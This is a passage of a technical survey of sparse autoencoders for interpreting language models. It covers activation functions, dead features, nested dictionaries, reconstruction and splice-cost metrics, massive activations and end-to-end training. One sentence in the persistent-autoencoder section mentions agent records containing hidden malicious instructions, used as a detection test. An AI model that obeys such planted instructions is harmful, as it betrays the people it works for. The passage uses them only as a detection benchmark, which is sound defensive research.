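$X$ is the batch of activations and $F$ is the resulting feature activations. Tokens still have $k$ active features on average, but the number can vary from token to token. The gradient again flows through the outputs that survive. In one such autoencoder, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

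This creates a problem after training, because a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving output in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold.

**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a threshold $\theta$ of its own and learn it during training. If $z$ is the encoder's output before the activation function, then

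$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. With a threshold of 1, an output of 0.9 becomes 0 and an output of 2 stays at 2. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the actual number of active features.

To train the threshold, they replace its true gradient with an artificial one, a technique called a straight-through estimator. In the usual version, the artificial derivatives are

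$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta} \to -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial H(z - \theta)}{\partial \theta} \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

when $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold, and zero otherwise.

The artificial derivatives are justified because the average loss over all activations changes smoothly with the threshold, even though the loss on one activation jumps. Raising $\theta$ a little turns the feature off on the few tokens where its output was just above the old threshold. This removes the penalty $\lambda$ on each of these tokens but usually increases the squared error. The threshold should go up if the penalty removed is larger on average than the error added, and down if it is smaller. The artificial derivatives estimate this difference from the tokens in the batch that fall inside the window. A narrow window contains few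 tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant.

During training, the count of active features affects only the thresholds. Only the squared error changes the encoder and decoder weights, so nothing pushes the feature strengths down.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than gated ones and at least as well as TopK, but they had more features active on over 10% of tokens. These features tended to be harder to interpret, although they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 features.

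It's hard to say which of the newer designs is best. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU on both models they tried, but on Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU usually harmed the model's predictions less. Each team found its own design at or near the top, and small differences could come from how carefully it tuned the alternatives. The advantage over the original ReLU design is much better established, since several teams found it independently.

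### Dead features

Some features stop activating during training and never recover. A feature that is inactive on a token contributes nothing to that token's reconstruction, so its encoder and decoder directions get no gradient from that token. If the feature is inactive on every token, training has almost no way to reactivate it. Researchers usually call a feature dead if it hasn't been active in the last 10 million tokens.

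Dead features become a bigger problem as the autoencoder gets wider. When Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent them, up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder died. Dead features waste computation and make the reconstruction worse, and a dictionary that has them can use far fewer features than its stated width.

Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead features new starting weights. Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss, which trains dead features on what the live ones missed. They first compute the error term $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then take the dead features with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and use the decoder to turn these outputs into an approximation $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

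$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The dead features now receive a gradient even though they play no part in the main reconstruction. If one of them learns a direction that is common in the error, its output can grow until it becomes active in the normal way.

The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. An autoencoder with 16 million features ended up with 7% of them dead when it was trained with this loss and its encoder and decoder directions started out parallel. Bussmann and colleagues use the same loss for BatchTopK.

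### Nested dictionaries

All of these designs treat the features as unordered. Matryoshka training orders them and requires the early ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced it for sparse autoencoders, mainly to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general feature should cover.

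The method chooses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full width. It then reconstructs each activation once for each size, using only the features up to that point. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applied the method to a model that reads medical scans, writes the loss as

$$L(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

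where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss. There is still only one encoder and one decoder, and the activation function can be any of those above.

One public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, described in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, reconstructs each activation five times, using the first 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. Feature 50 is used in all five reconstructions, so it has to be useful when only 127 other features are available, while feature 20,000 is used only in the last and can be more specialised. Common and general concepts should therefore end up near the start of the dictionary.

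Nesting limits how freely the early features can specialise, but this seems to make the full reconstruction only slightly worse. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared BatchTopK autoencoders with and without nesting, both with about 20 active features per token. Nesting reduced the variance explained from 94% to 92% on Pythia-160M and from 73% to 72% on Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the ordering doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same useful features.

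### The scale of real runs

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, when it was unclear whether it would work on a large commercial model. They used the ReLU design with an L1 penalty and trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

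The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from roughly 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features, which was more than four times as many as the middle one but at eight times the width. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead features, and Gao and colleagues' result with 16 million features soon supported this expectation.

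Gao and colleagues trained that autoencoder on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. They found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so doubling the width required about 57% more tokens. Each token also takes more compute to process in a wider autoencoder, and they didn't have enough compute to train the largest one until it stopped improving. The error fell predictably as width increased, but towards a floor above zero, which a later section discusses.

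More recent public releases cover many more layers, with narrower dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) has autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, with L0 targets of 10 and 100. At four layers of each model, the residual stream dictionaries go up to about a million features, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 262,000 features and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most users.

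These autoencoders use JumpReLU and a version of the Matryoshka loss. McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual penalty for each active feature with one that grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, so reaching a particular sparsity no longer requires trial and error, as it did in the original JumpReLU design. They also added a penalty that discourages features from being active on a large share of tokens. For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, they started with the autoencoders for the base models and continued training them on activations produced as the instruction-tuned models answered users' prompts.

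McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training method of the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024. According to a table reproduced on AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* page, that release used 4 billion training tokens for dictionaries of about 16,000 features, 8 billion for most wider ones and 16 billion for those with about a million.

In 2026, researchers at Alibaba released JumpReLU autoencoders on a similar scale for the company's Qwen3 models, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Those for the 1.7-billion-parameter model have widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. The team trained on about 9 billion tokens of educational web text, using 14 GPUs.

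### Changes to the design in 2026

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all fix the general shape of the activation function in advance. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) learn the shape during training. Their activation function is a ratio of two polynomials, with negative results set to zero. All features share it, so it adds only 20 parameters to the autoencoder. They start from an existing autoencoder, choose coefficients that copy its activation function, and then train the coefficients along with the rest of the autoencoder while holding L0 almost constant.

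The squared error fell in all eight of their main comparisons:

| Language model | Original design | L0 | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | ReLU | 51 | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 32 | 9.3% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 501 | 75.4% |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 314 | 5.0% |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 640 | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 1,272 | 69.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.9% |
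| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 640 | 4.9% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the large gains over ReLU. Yin and colleagues repeated the process on one Pythia autoencoder with the activation function frozen, and this produced only 7% of the improvement. When they let the activation function change, it began as an ordinary ReLU and developed a steep rise near zero, much like the jump in JumpReLU. This is good evidence that the jump is useful, because the starting point wasn't biased towards it.

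The two largest reductions come from autoencoders that are hardly sparse. An L0 of 501 is very high for Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The reduction was 25% for a narrower ReLU autoencoder on the same model, with about 40 active features, and 0.6% for a TopK autoencoder with about 20. Anyone using TopK or JumpReLU at the usual levels of sparsity should expect a small improvement. Yin and colleagues didn't study whether the features become easier or harder to interpret, beyond checking that simple classifiers could still use them about equally well.

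*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shrinks the decoder by giving each direction only a few non-zero coordinates, at positions picked before training. With seven per direction on Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder had 293 times fewer numbers to learn, and the autoencoder kept 84% of the full version's score for preserving the model's predictions. This could reduce the storage needed for very wide dictionaries, but with a noticeable loss of accuracy.

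Luo and colleagues changed how the autoencoder handles a sequence. A standard autoencoder encodes every token separately, although the topic of a text, for instance, usually stays the same for many tokens. In their Persistent Sparse Autoencoder, each feature has a running state as well as a feature activation. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$, its state is

$$s_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\, s_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \rho_j)\, a_j^{(t)},$$

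and the decoder uses the states to reconstruct the activation. Training sets the persistence $\rho_j$ of each feature, between 0 and 0.999. At 0, the state is just the current feature activation. At 0.9, it takes about seven tokens to fall by half once the feature stops being active. Because the state depends on earlier tokens, Luo and colleagues had to train on unbroken sequences of 256 tokens instead of shuffling every token separately.

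The new design didn't improve reconstruction. It explained 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M, compared with 94% for BatchTopK, and both designs explained 73% on Gemma 2 2B. The new design also had about three more active features per token, and its decoder could use states left over from earlier tokens. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states per token, the results stayed within the range of the standard designs.

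The gain was in what the most persistent features represented. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject. The classifier did nearly as well with the most persistent features as with features chosen using the subject labels. In another test, Gemma 2 2B processed records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in a document or tool result. The slowest 1% of features could still be used to detect the hidden instructions hundreds of tokens later, when detection from fast features had fallen towards chance. However, the slow features were harder to describe. On Gemma 2 2B, automatically written explanations scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones.

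## How much does a language model lose when it runs on the reconstruction?

Training keeps the squared error small, but even a small squared error can change the model's predictions. Researchers therefore also replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, usually at every token, leave out the error term, and run the later layers as normal. If the predictions barely change, the features capture most of the information those layers use. Much worse predictions mean that the autoencoder has missed something the model uses, however readable its features are.

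### Four measures

**Variance unexplained** compares the squared error with how much the activations vary:

$$\text{variance unexplained} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. A perfect autoencoder scores 0, and one that always outputs $\bar{x}$ scores 1. This measure takes little compute because it doesn't involve the later layers, so it also can't show whether those layers depend on the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

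**Splice cost** is the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{splice cost} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

The increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction is measured in nats, because the loss uses natural logarithms. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the model assigns the actual next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. Adding the error term back to the reconstruction would reduce the increase to zero (see the next section).

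**KL divergence** compares the whole distribution of predictions. If $p_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ is its probability after splicing, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

Suppose the model originally gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42.

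**Loss recovered** puts the splice cost on a scale set by a deliberately bad replacement, an activation of all zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original activation, 0 means it works no better than zeros, and a negative score means it works worse than zeros. The measure is still common in 2026, and Mendoza-Smith and Yin et al. both report it.

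Loss recovered makes autoencoders on the residual stream look better than they are. Its baseline zeroes the stream, which removes everything the model has computed so far for the token. The resulting loss is so high that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score, as Gao and colleagues point out.

The percentage of loss recovered can make large differences between autoencoders look small. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, whose loss on their test text was 3.139 nats. Splicing in the reconstructions from two of these autoencoders, each with about 40 active features per token, raised the loss by 0.228 and 0.099 nats. If zeroing the stream left the model guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8 nats, and the two autoencoders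 would recover 97.0% and 98.7% of the loss. The second raises the loss by less than half as much as the first, but their scores differ by less than two percentage points. An autoencoder that raised the loss by a whole nat, which reduces the probability of the correct token by 63%, would still score 87%.

### GPT-4 in 2024

Gao and colleagues proposed a more meaningful scale: the training compute a language model would need to match the spliced model's loss. They could measure this because they had a series of models of different sizes with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. When they spliced their autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes the result as equivalent to a model trained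 with "roughly 10x less compute".

The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activation. Both numbers can be right because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. The 10% figure is more useful for judging whether the features account for what GPT-4 can do. It describes one autoencoder on a 2023 model and shouldn't be read as an estimate for current models. OpenAI suggested that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

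Gao and colleagues also tested how well squared error tracks the harm to the language model's predictions. When they kept the number of active features fixed and varied only the width, the increase in the model's loss and the KL divergence both followed a smooth power law in the squared error. This pattern could break when they changed the number of active features after training. At the same squared error, TopK autoencoders also harmed the predictions less than other designs did. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide only when comparing similar autoencoders.

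### Splice costs in 2026

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much nine open models lose on Wikipedia text when they run on the reconstruction. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at a middle layer, with 64 active features per token and four times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

| Language model | Loss before splicing | Splice cost |
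|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.958 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.725 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.107 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.884 | 0.080 |

Gao and colleagues' comparison can be roughly repeated with the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size. After splicing, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the untouched Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the activations at one layer cancels out the benefit of having nearly five times as many parameters. But Pythia-1.4B's loss after splicing, 3.298, is still far below Pythia-160M's 3.953.

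These were small training runs, with 5 million distinct tokens and at most about 16,000 features, so wider dictionaries with more training should do better. The loss also depends on the layer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured a loss after splicing of 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at the final layer. Among Braun and colleagues' standard autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, one at layer 2 had a splice cost of 0.10 with 18 active features, while one at layer 10 had a splice cost of 0.20 even with 75. We can therefore compare splice costs directly only when the model, layer, text and number of active features are the same.

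For large public releases, Delisle and Tan measured unexplained variance instead. In Gemma Scope 2, a dictionary of about 16,000 features for a middle layer of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model left 12.4% of the variance unexplained with 61 active features. Making the dictionary four times as wide reduced this to only 11.3%.

A few tokens with unusually long activations can greatly increase the measured error. Qwen Scope's dictionaries, released in 2026 for Qwen models, were trained without activations of extreme length. Delisle and Tan tested two of them on ordinary text at an early layer of Qwen3-8B and found that they left 102% and 110% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always using the average activation. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations lowered these figures to 24% and 21%.

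A dictionary trained without the longest activations can greatly increase the model's loss when it is spliced in at every token. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 Small autoencoders this way, and the loss after splicing was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for autoencoders trained on all activations. It would be safer to leave the original activation in place on the tokens with the longest activations.

### Is the error worse than random noise?

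Splicing in a reconstruction could worsen a model's predictions simply because of the size of the error, since any change to an activation is likely to do some harm. To test this, Wes Gurnee (posting as wesg, 2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared reconstructions with vectors at the same distance from the original activation but in random directions. The test used public autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and about 2 million tokens of text.

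Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions, as measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. They also raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the effect wasn't due to a few extreme tokens.

The direction of the error, rather than shrinkage, was responsible for the change in the model's predictions. Reconstructions from these autoencoders are too short, but scaling the original activation down to the same length, without changing its direction, had almost no effect on the predictions. Stretching the reconstruction back to the correct length slightly increased the KL divergence.

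Another possibility was that reconstruction errors on different tokens were correlated and added up, while random errors tended to cancel. When wesg replaced the activation at only one token, the total damage fell, but the reconstruction still changed that token's prediction more than twice as much as the random vector did. When wesg repeated the random replacement 500 times for individual tokens, many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, and many others were far worse.

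These results suggested that autoencoders were systematically losing something important. However, wesg raised a possible flaw in the comparison. Activations may vary mostly within part of the available space, and the rest may have little effect on the model's output. Suppose a stream has 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in the unused dimensions, while an autoencoder's error might fall almost entirely in the 500 that the model uses. The random error would then do less damage for that reason alone.

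Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation later the same year in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random direction. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations from other tokens. Under the linear representation hypothesis, such a difference is a combination of concept directions, so it should point towards parts of the space that the model uses.

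With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the random changes and the reconstructions had nearly the same effects for autoencoders with different numbers of active features. The match varied considerably between layers, which Lee and Heimersheim say is still unexplained. They also relied mainly on averages, and the pattern was less clear for individual tokens.

Their reply is a convincing argument against the word "pathological", since an autoencoder's error seems to do about as much harm as an ordinary difference of the same length between two activations. But splicing in the reconstruction still raises the model's loss by the same amount. The model is several times more sensitive to some directions than to others, and the squared error weights them all equally, so training doesn't directly push an autoencoder to be most accurate in the directions that affect the model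 most.

### One direction can hide the rest of the error

Variance unexplained has another weakness, which Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations. These are unusually large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce them, and attention heads attend heavily to the tokens that have them. Because of these values, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied.

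If this direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Each $U$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained, for all directions, for the dominant direction alone, or for everything else. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{dominant}}$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{total}}$ is roughly $(1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen2.5-7B, $1 - w$, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, is only 0.0011. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so $U_{\text{total}}$ understates the error there by a factor of about 890.

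| Language model | Variance along dominant direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The overall score also ranks the autoencoders wrongly. It puts Qwen2.5-7B's first in the table and Gemma 2 9B's last, but Qwen2.5-7B's is the worst outside the dominant direction. The autoencoders still capture a good deal of structure outside that direction. On GPT-2 Small, for example, the autoencoder leaves 14% of it unexplained, while keeping the 64 largest principal components for each token, excluding the dominant one, leaves 36%.

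How much this affects a published score depends on how the researchers prepared the activations. For the median Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the fraction of variance left unexplained is about twice as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall. For the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the two fractions are usually within about 5% of each other. OpenAI's autoencoders avoid the problem because they rescale every activation to the same length, so the massive ones no longer dominate. Converting one OpenAI autoencoder's reconstructions back to the original scale raises the ratio of the two fractions from 1.03 to 10.9.

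Delisle and Tan also found that massive activations distort judgements about which features matter. They defined a feature's importance as the rise in loss when they set that feature to zero in the reconstruction. They then trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. We would expect the most important features to recur more often, since they should be the easiest to find again.

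The explanation is that there are infinitely many ways to build a single direction out of sparse features. Suppose the activation is $(10, 0)$, entirely along the dominant direction. One feature with the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it at strength 10. So can two features at strength 10 with the directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, because their sideways parts cancel. In general, two directions at an angle $\theta$ on either side of the dominant one reconstruct an activation of length $a$ exactly if each has the strength

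$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}.$$

Any angle below 90 degrees from the dominant direction works, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, the sideways part can point in any direction perpendicular to the dominant one. A TopK autoencoder limits only the number of active features, so a budget of 64 doesn't favor one solution over another. Different starting weights lead to different solutions, which can be very dissimilar. At 80 degrees, if two pairs have perpendicular sideways parts, a feature from one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with a feature from the other.

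This also explains why such features seem so important. At 80 degrees, each feature must have a strength of 28.8 to reconstruct an activation of length 10. Removing one leaves nothing to cancel the other's sideways part, and the error has length 28.8. Removing both leaves an error of length 10. The large effect of removing one feature is therefore partly an artefact of how the autoencoder divided up the direction.

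The proof covers an activation with nothing else in it, but similar groups of features appear in real dictionaries. In each of the ten models, between 38 and 106 features (about 1% of the working features) were partly aligned with the dominant direction and almost never recurred. On the tokens with massive activations in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were aligned with the direction to some degree.

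Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation directly. For a group of partly aligned features, they added up the squared lengths of the features' sideways parts and divided the total by the squared length of the parts' sum. The ratio was 457 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B, while for random groups of features it was just below 1.

An L1 penalty discourages these solutions because the pair of features needs a larger total strength than a single aligned feature. In autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested. This is an advantage of the old design, despite its shrinkage. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 Small raised the share of top features that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

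The number of partly aligned features rose from about 65 to 1,307 under the penalty, so it didn't simply replace each group with one aligned feature. Most of the partly aligned features now recurred, however. In other GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings, the same penalty left almost no features active, so it needs careful tuning.

**Removing the direction before training.** Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add the component back unchanged to the reconstruction. If $v$ is the unit vector in the dominant direction, this component is $\big(v \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\,v$, and the autoencoder never has to reconstruct it.

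The removed part has to be added back because the model depends on it. Replacing it with its average value raised Qwen2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2 Small's from 3.93 to 4.73. In GPT-2 Small, however, using a separate average for each position in the text left the loss almost unchanged. In that model, the direction seems to carry very little information about the text beyond the token's position.

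| Language model | Top 50 features that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, direction removed | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.5% | 73.0% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 2.8% |

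The error outside the dominant direction also fell, by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Part of the improvement comes from the extra number that carries the removed direction. When Delisle and Tan cut the active features to 63 to compensate, Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of its improvement in reconstruction, while three other models kept 68% to 80%. The small reductions in splice cost are less certain. On GPT-2 Small, averaged over three training runs, the loss after splicing was 4.114 for the standard autoencoder and 4.116 for the adjusted one with 63 features. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model with a large and clear benefit.

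For an existing dictionary, we can get much the same improvement in the ranking by ignoring every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of working features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. It doesn't change the reconstruction, so the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction stays the same.

To test whether the new rankings select more useful features, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each and used them to change whether the model gave a higher probability to "is" or "are". They copied the features' activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success only if copying from a sentence that differed in a noun other than the subject had no effect.

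Edits to features from the standard ranking never succeeded on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B. Excluding the partly aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, so most edits on these models still failed. On Gemma 2 2B, where the original ranking was already reliable, the success rate stayed at about 65%.

Removing the direction before training also had mixed effects on feature labels. Language models described the top features more accurately for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but less accurately for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that recur across training runs stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations aren't the main reason that runs differ. A later section covers these differences.

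### Training on the predictions

If the splice cost is what matters, an obvious solution is to train the autoencoder to reduce it. Braun and colleagues did this with end-to-end training. They splice the autoencoder into the model during training, keep the model's own weights fixed, and replace the squared error with the KL divergence between the spliced and original predictions. The L1 penalty stays. A second version of the loss also penalises differences between the spliced and original activations at every later layer:

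$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k} \lVert \hat{h}_k - h_k \rVert^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the original activation at a later layer $k$, $\hat{h}_k$ is the activation there after splicing, and $n$ is a count of layers that scales the sum. The pure version leaves out the last term.

At the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions increased GPT-2 Small's loss less than 45% as much as the standard autoencoder did. For a loss increase of about 0.145, the standard autoencoder needed 69 active features per token and the pure end-to-end version needed 28. The version with the extra term had a slightly smaller increase, 0.125, with 37 active features. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard autoencoder twice as much data or a wider dictionary did not noticeably reduce the difference in loss.

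The pure version's reconstructions lead to similar predictions, but the activations at later layers are much further from the originals than with a standard autoencoder. The spliced model may therefore reach the same answer through a different computation, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to understand the original one. Two training runs also produced quite different features. The extra term largely fixes both problems. With it, the later activations are about as accurate as with standard training, and the features recur about as reliably. The version with the extra term is therefore the better choice for interpretability.

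A smaller increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction didn't make individual features more influential. Lee and Heimersheim added the decoder directions of inactive features to GPT-2 Small's activations and measured the change in predictions. Directions from end-to-end autoencoders had no more effect than standard ones, and those from the pure end-to-end version had the least. The errors of end-to-end autoencoders were different, though. Moving an activation a short way along the error direction changed the predictions very little, but the effect rose sharply at a distance of about 50, more than half the average distance between two activations at that layer. This fits the training objective, which allows large errors that don't affect the model.

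Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a much cheaper way to get most of the benefit. The autoencoder trains on squared error as usual, then switches to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Each batch gets its own $\alpha$, treated as a constant, so the two parts always have equal weight and the total stays on the scale of the original loss. Settings such as the sparsity penalty therefore still work without retuning.

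The short fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the loss added by splicing in the reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features, in about half the time. It did worse at 20 active features, where it was still improving when training ended.

The compute savings can be much larger than half. Karvonen gives the example of training six autoencoders at a model's middle layer. End-to-end training has to run the whole model instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the compute. Computing the KL divergence and its gradient multiplies it by four. The six autoencoders can also no longer share one set of activations, so producing the activations could take up to 48 times as much compute in total. The fine-tune needs this extra compute only for the last few percent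 of training.

Several simpler corrections also worked. A small trainable layer after the autoencoder gave about 60% of the improvement, and so did a linear correction. Even a rank-2 update to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half. Combining the corrections with the fine-tune added little, which suggests that they all fix the same simple fault in ordinary training, though Karvonen didn't identify it.

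A lower splice cost didn't reliably produce better features. Karvonen used SAEBench, which tests how well features match known concepts and how cleanly researchers can use them to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning made ReLU autoencoders better at detecting concepts with a single feature, but worse at removing misleading associations from a classifier. It changed TopK autoencoders' scores less, raising some and lowering others. Fully end-to-end autoencoders scored noticeably lower on several tests than fine-tuned standard ones with similar splice costs. Karvonen suggests this may be because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts together, but also notes that the tests favour neatly separated features, which the model may not use.

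## What is the error term, and what does adding it back guarantee?

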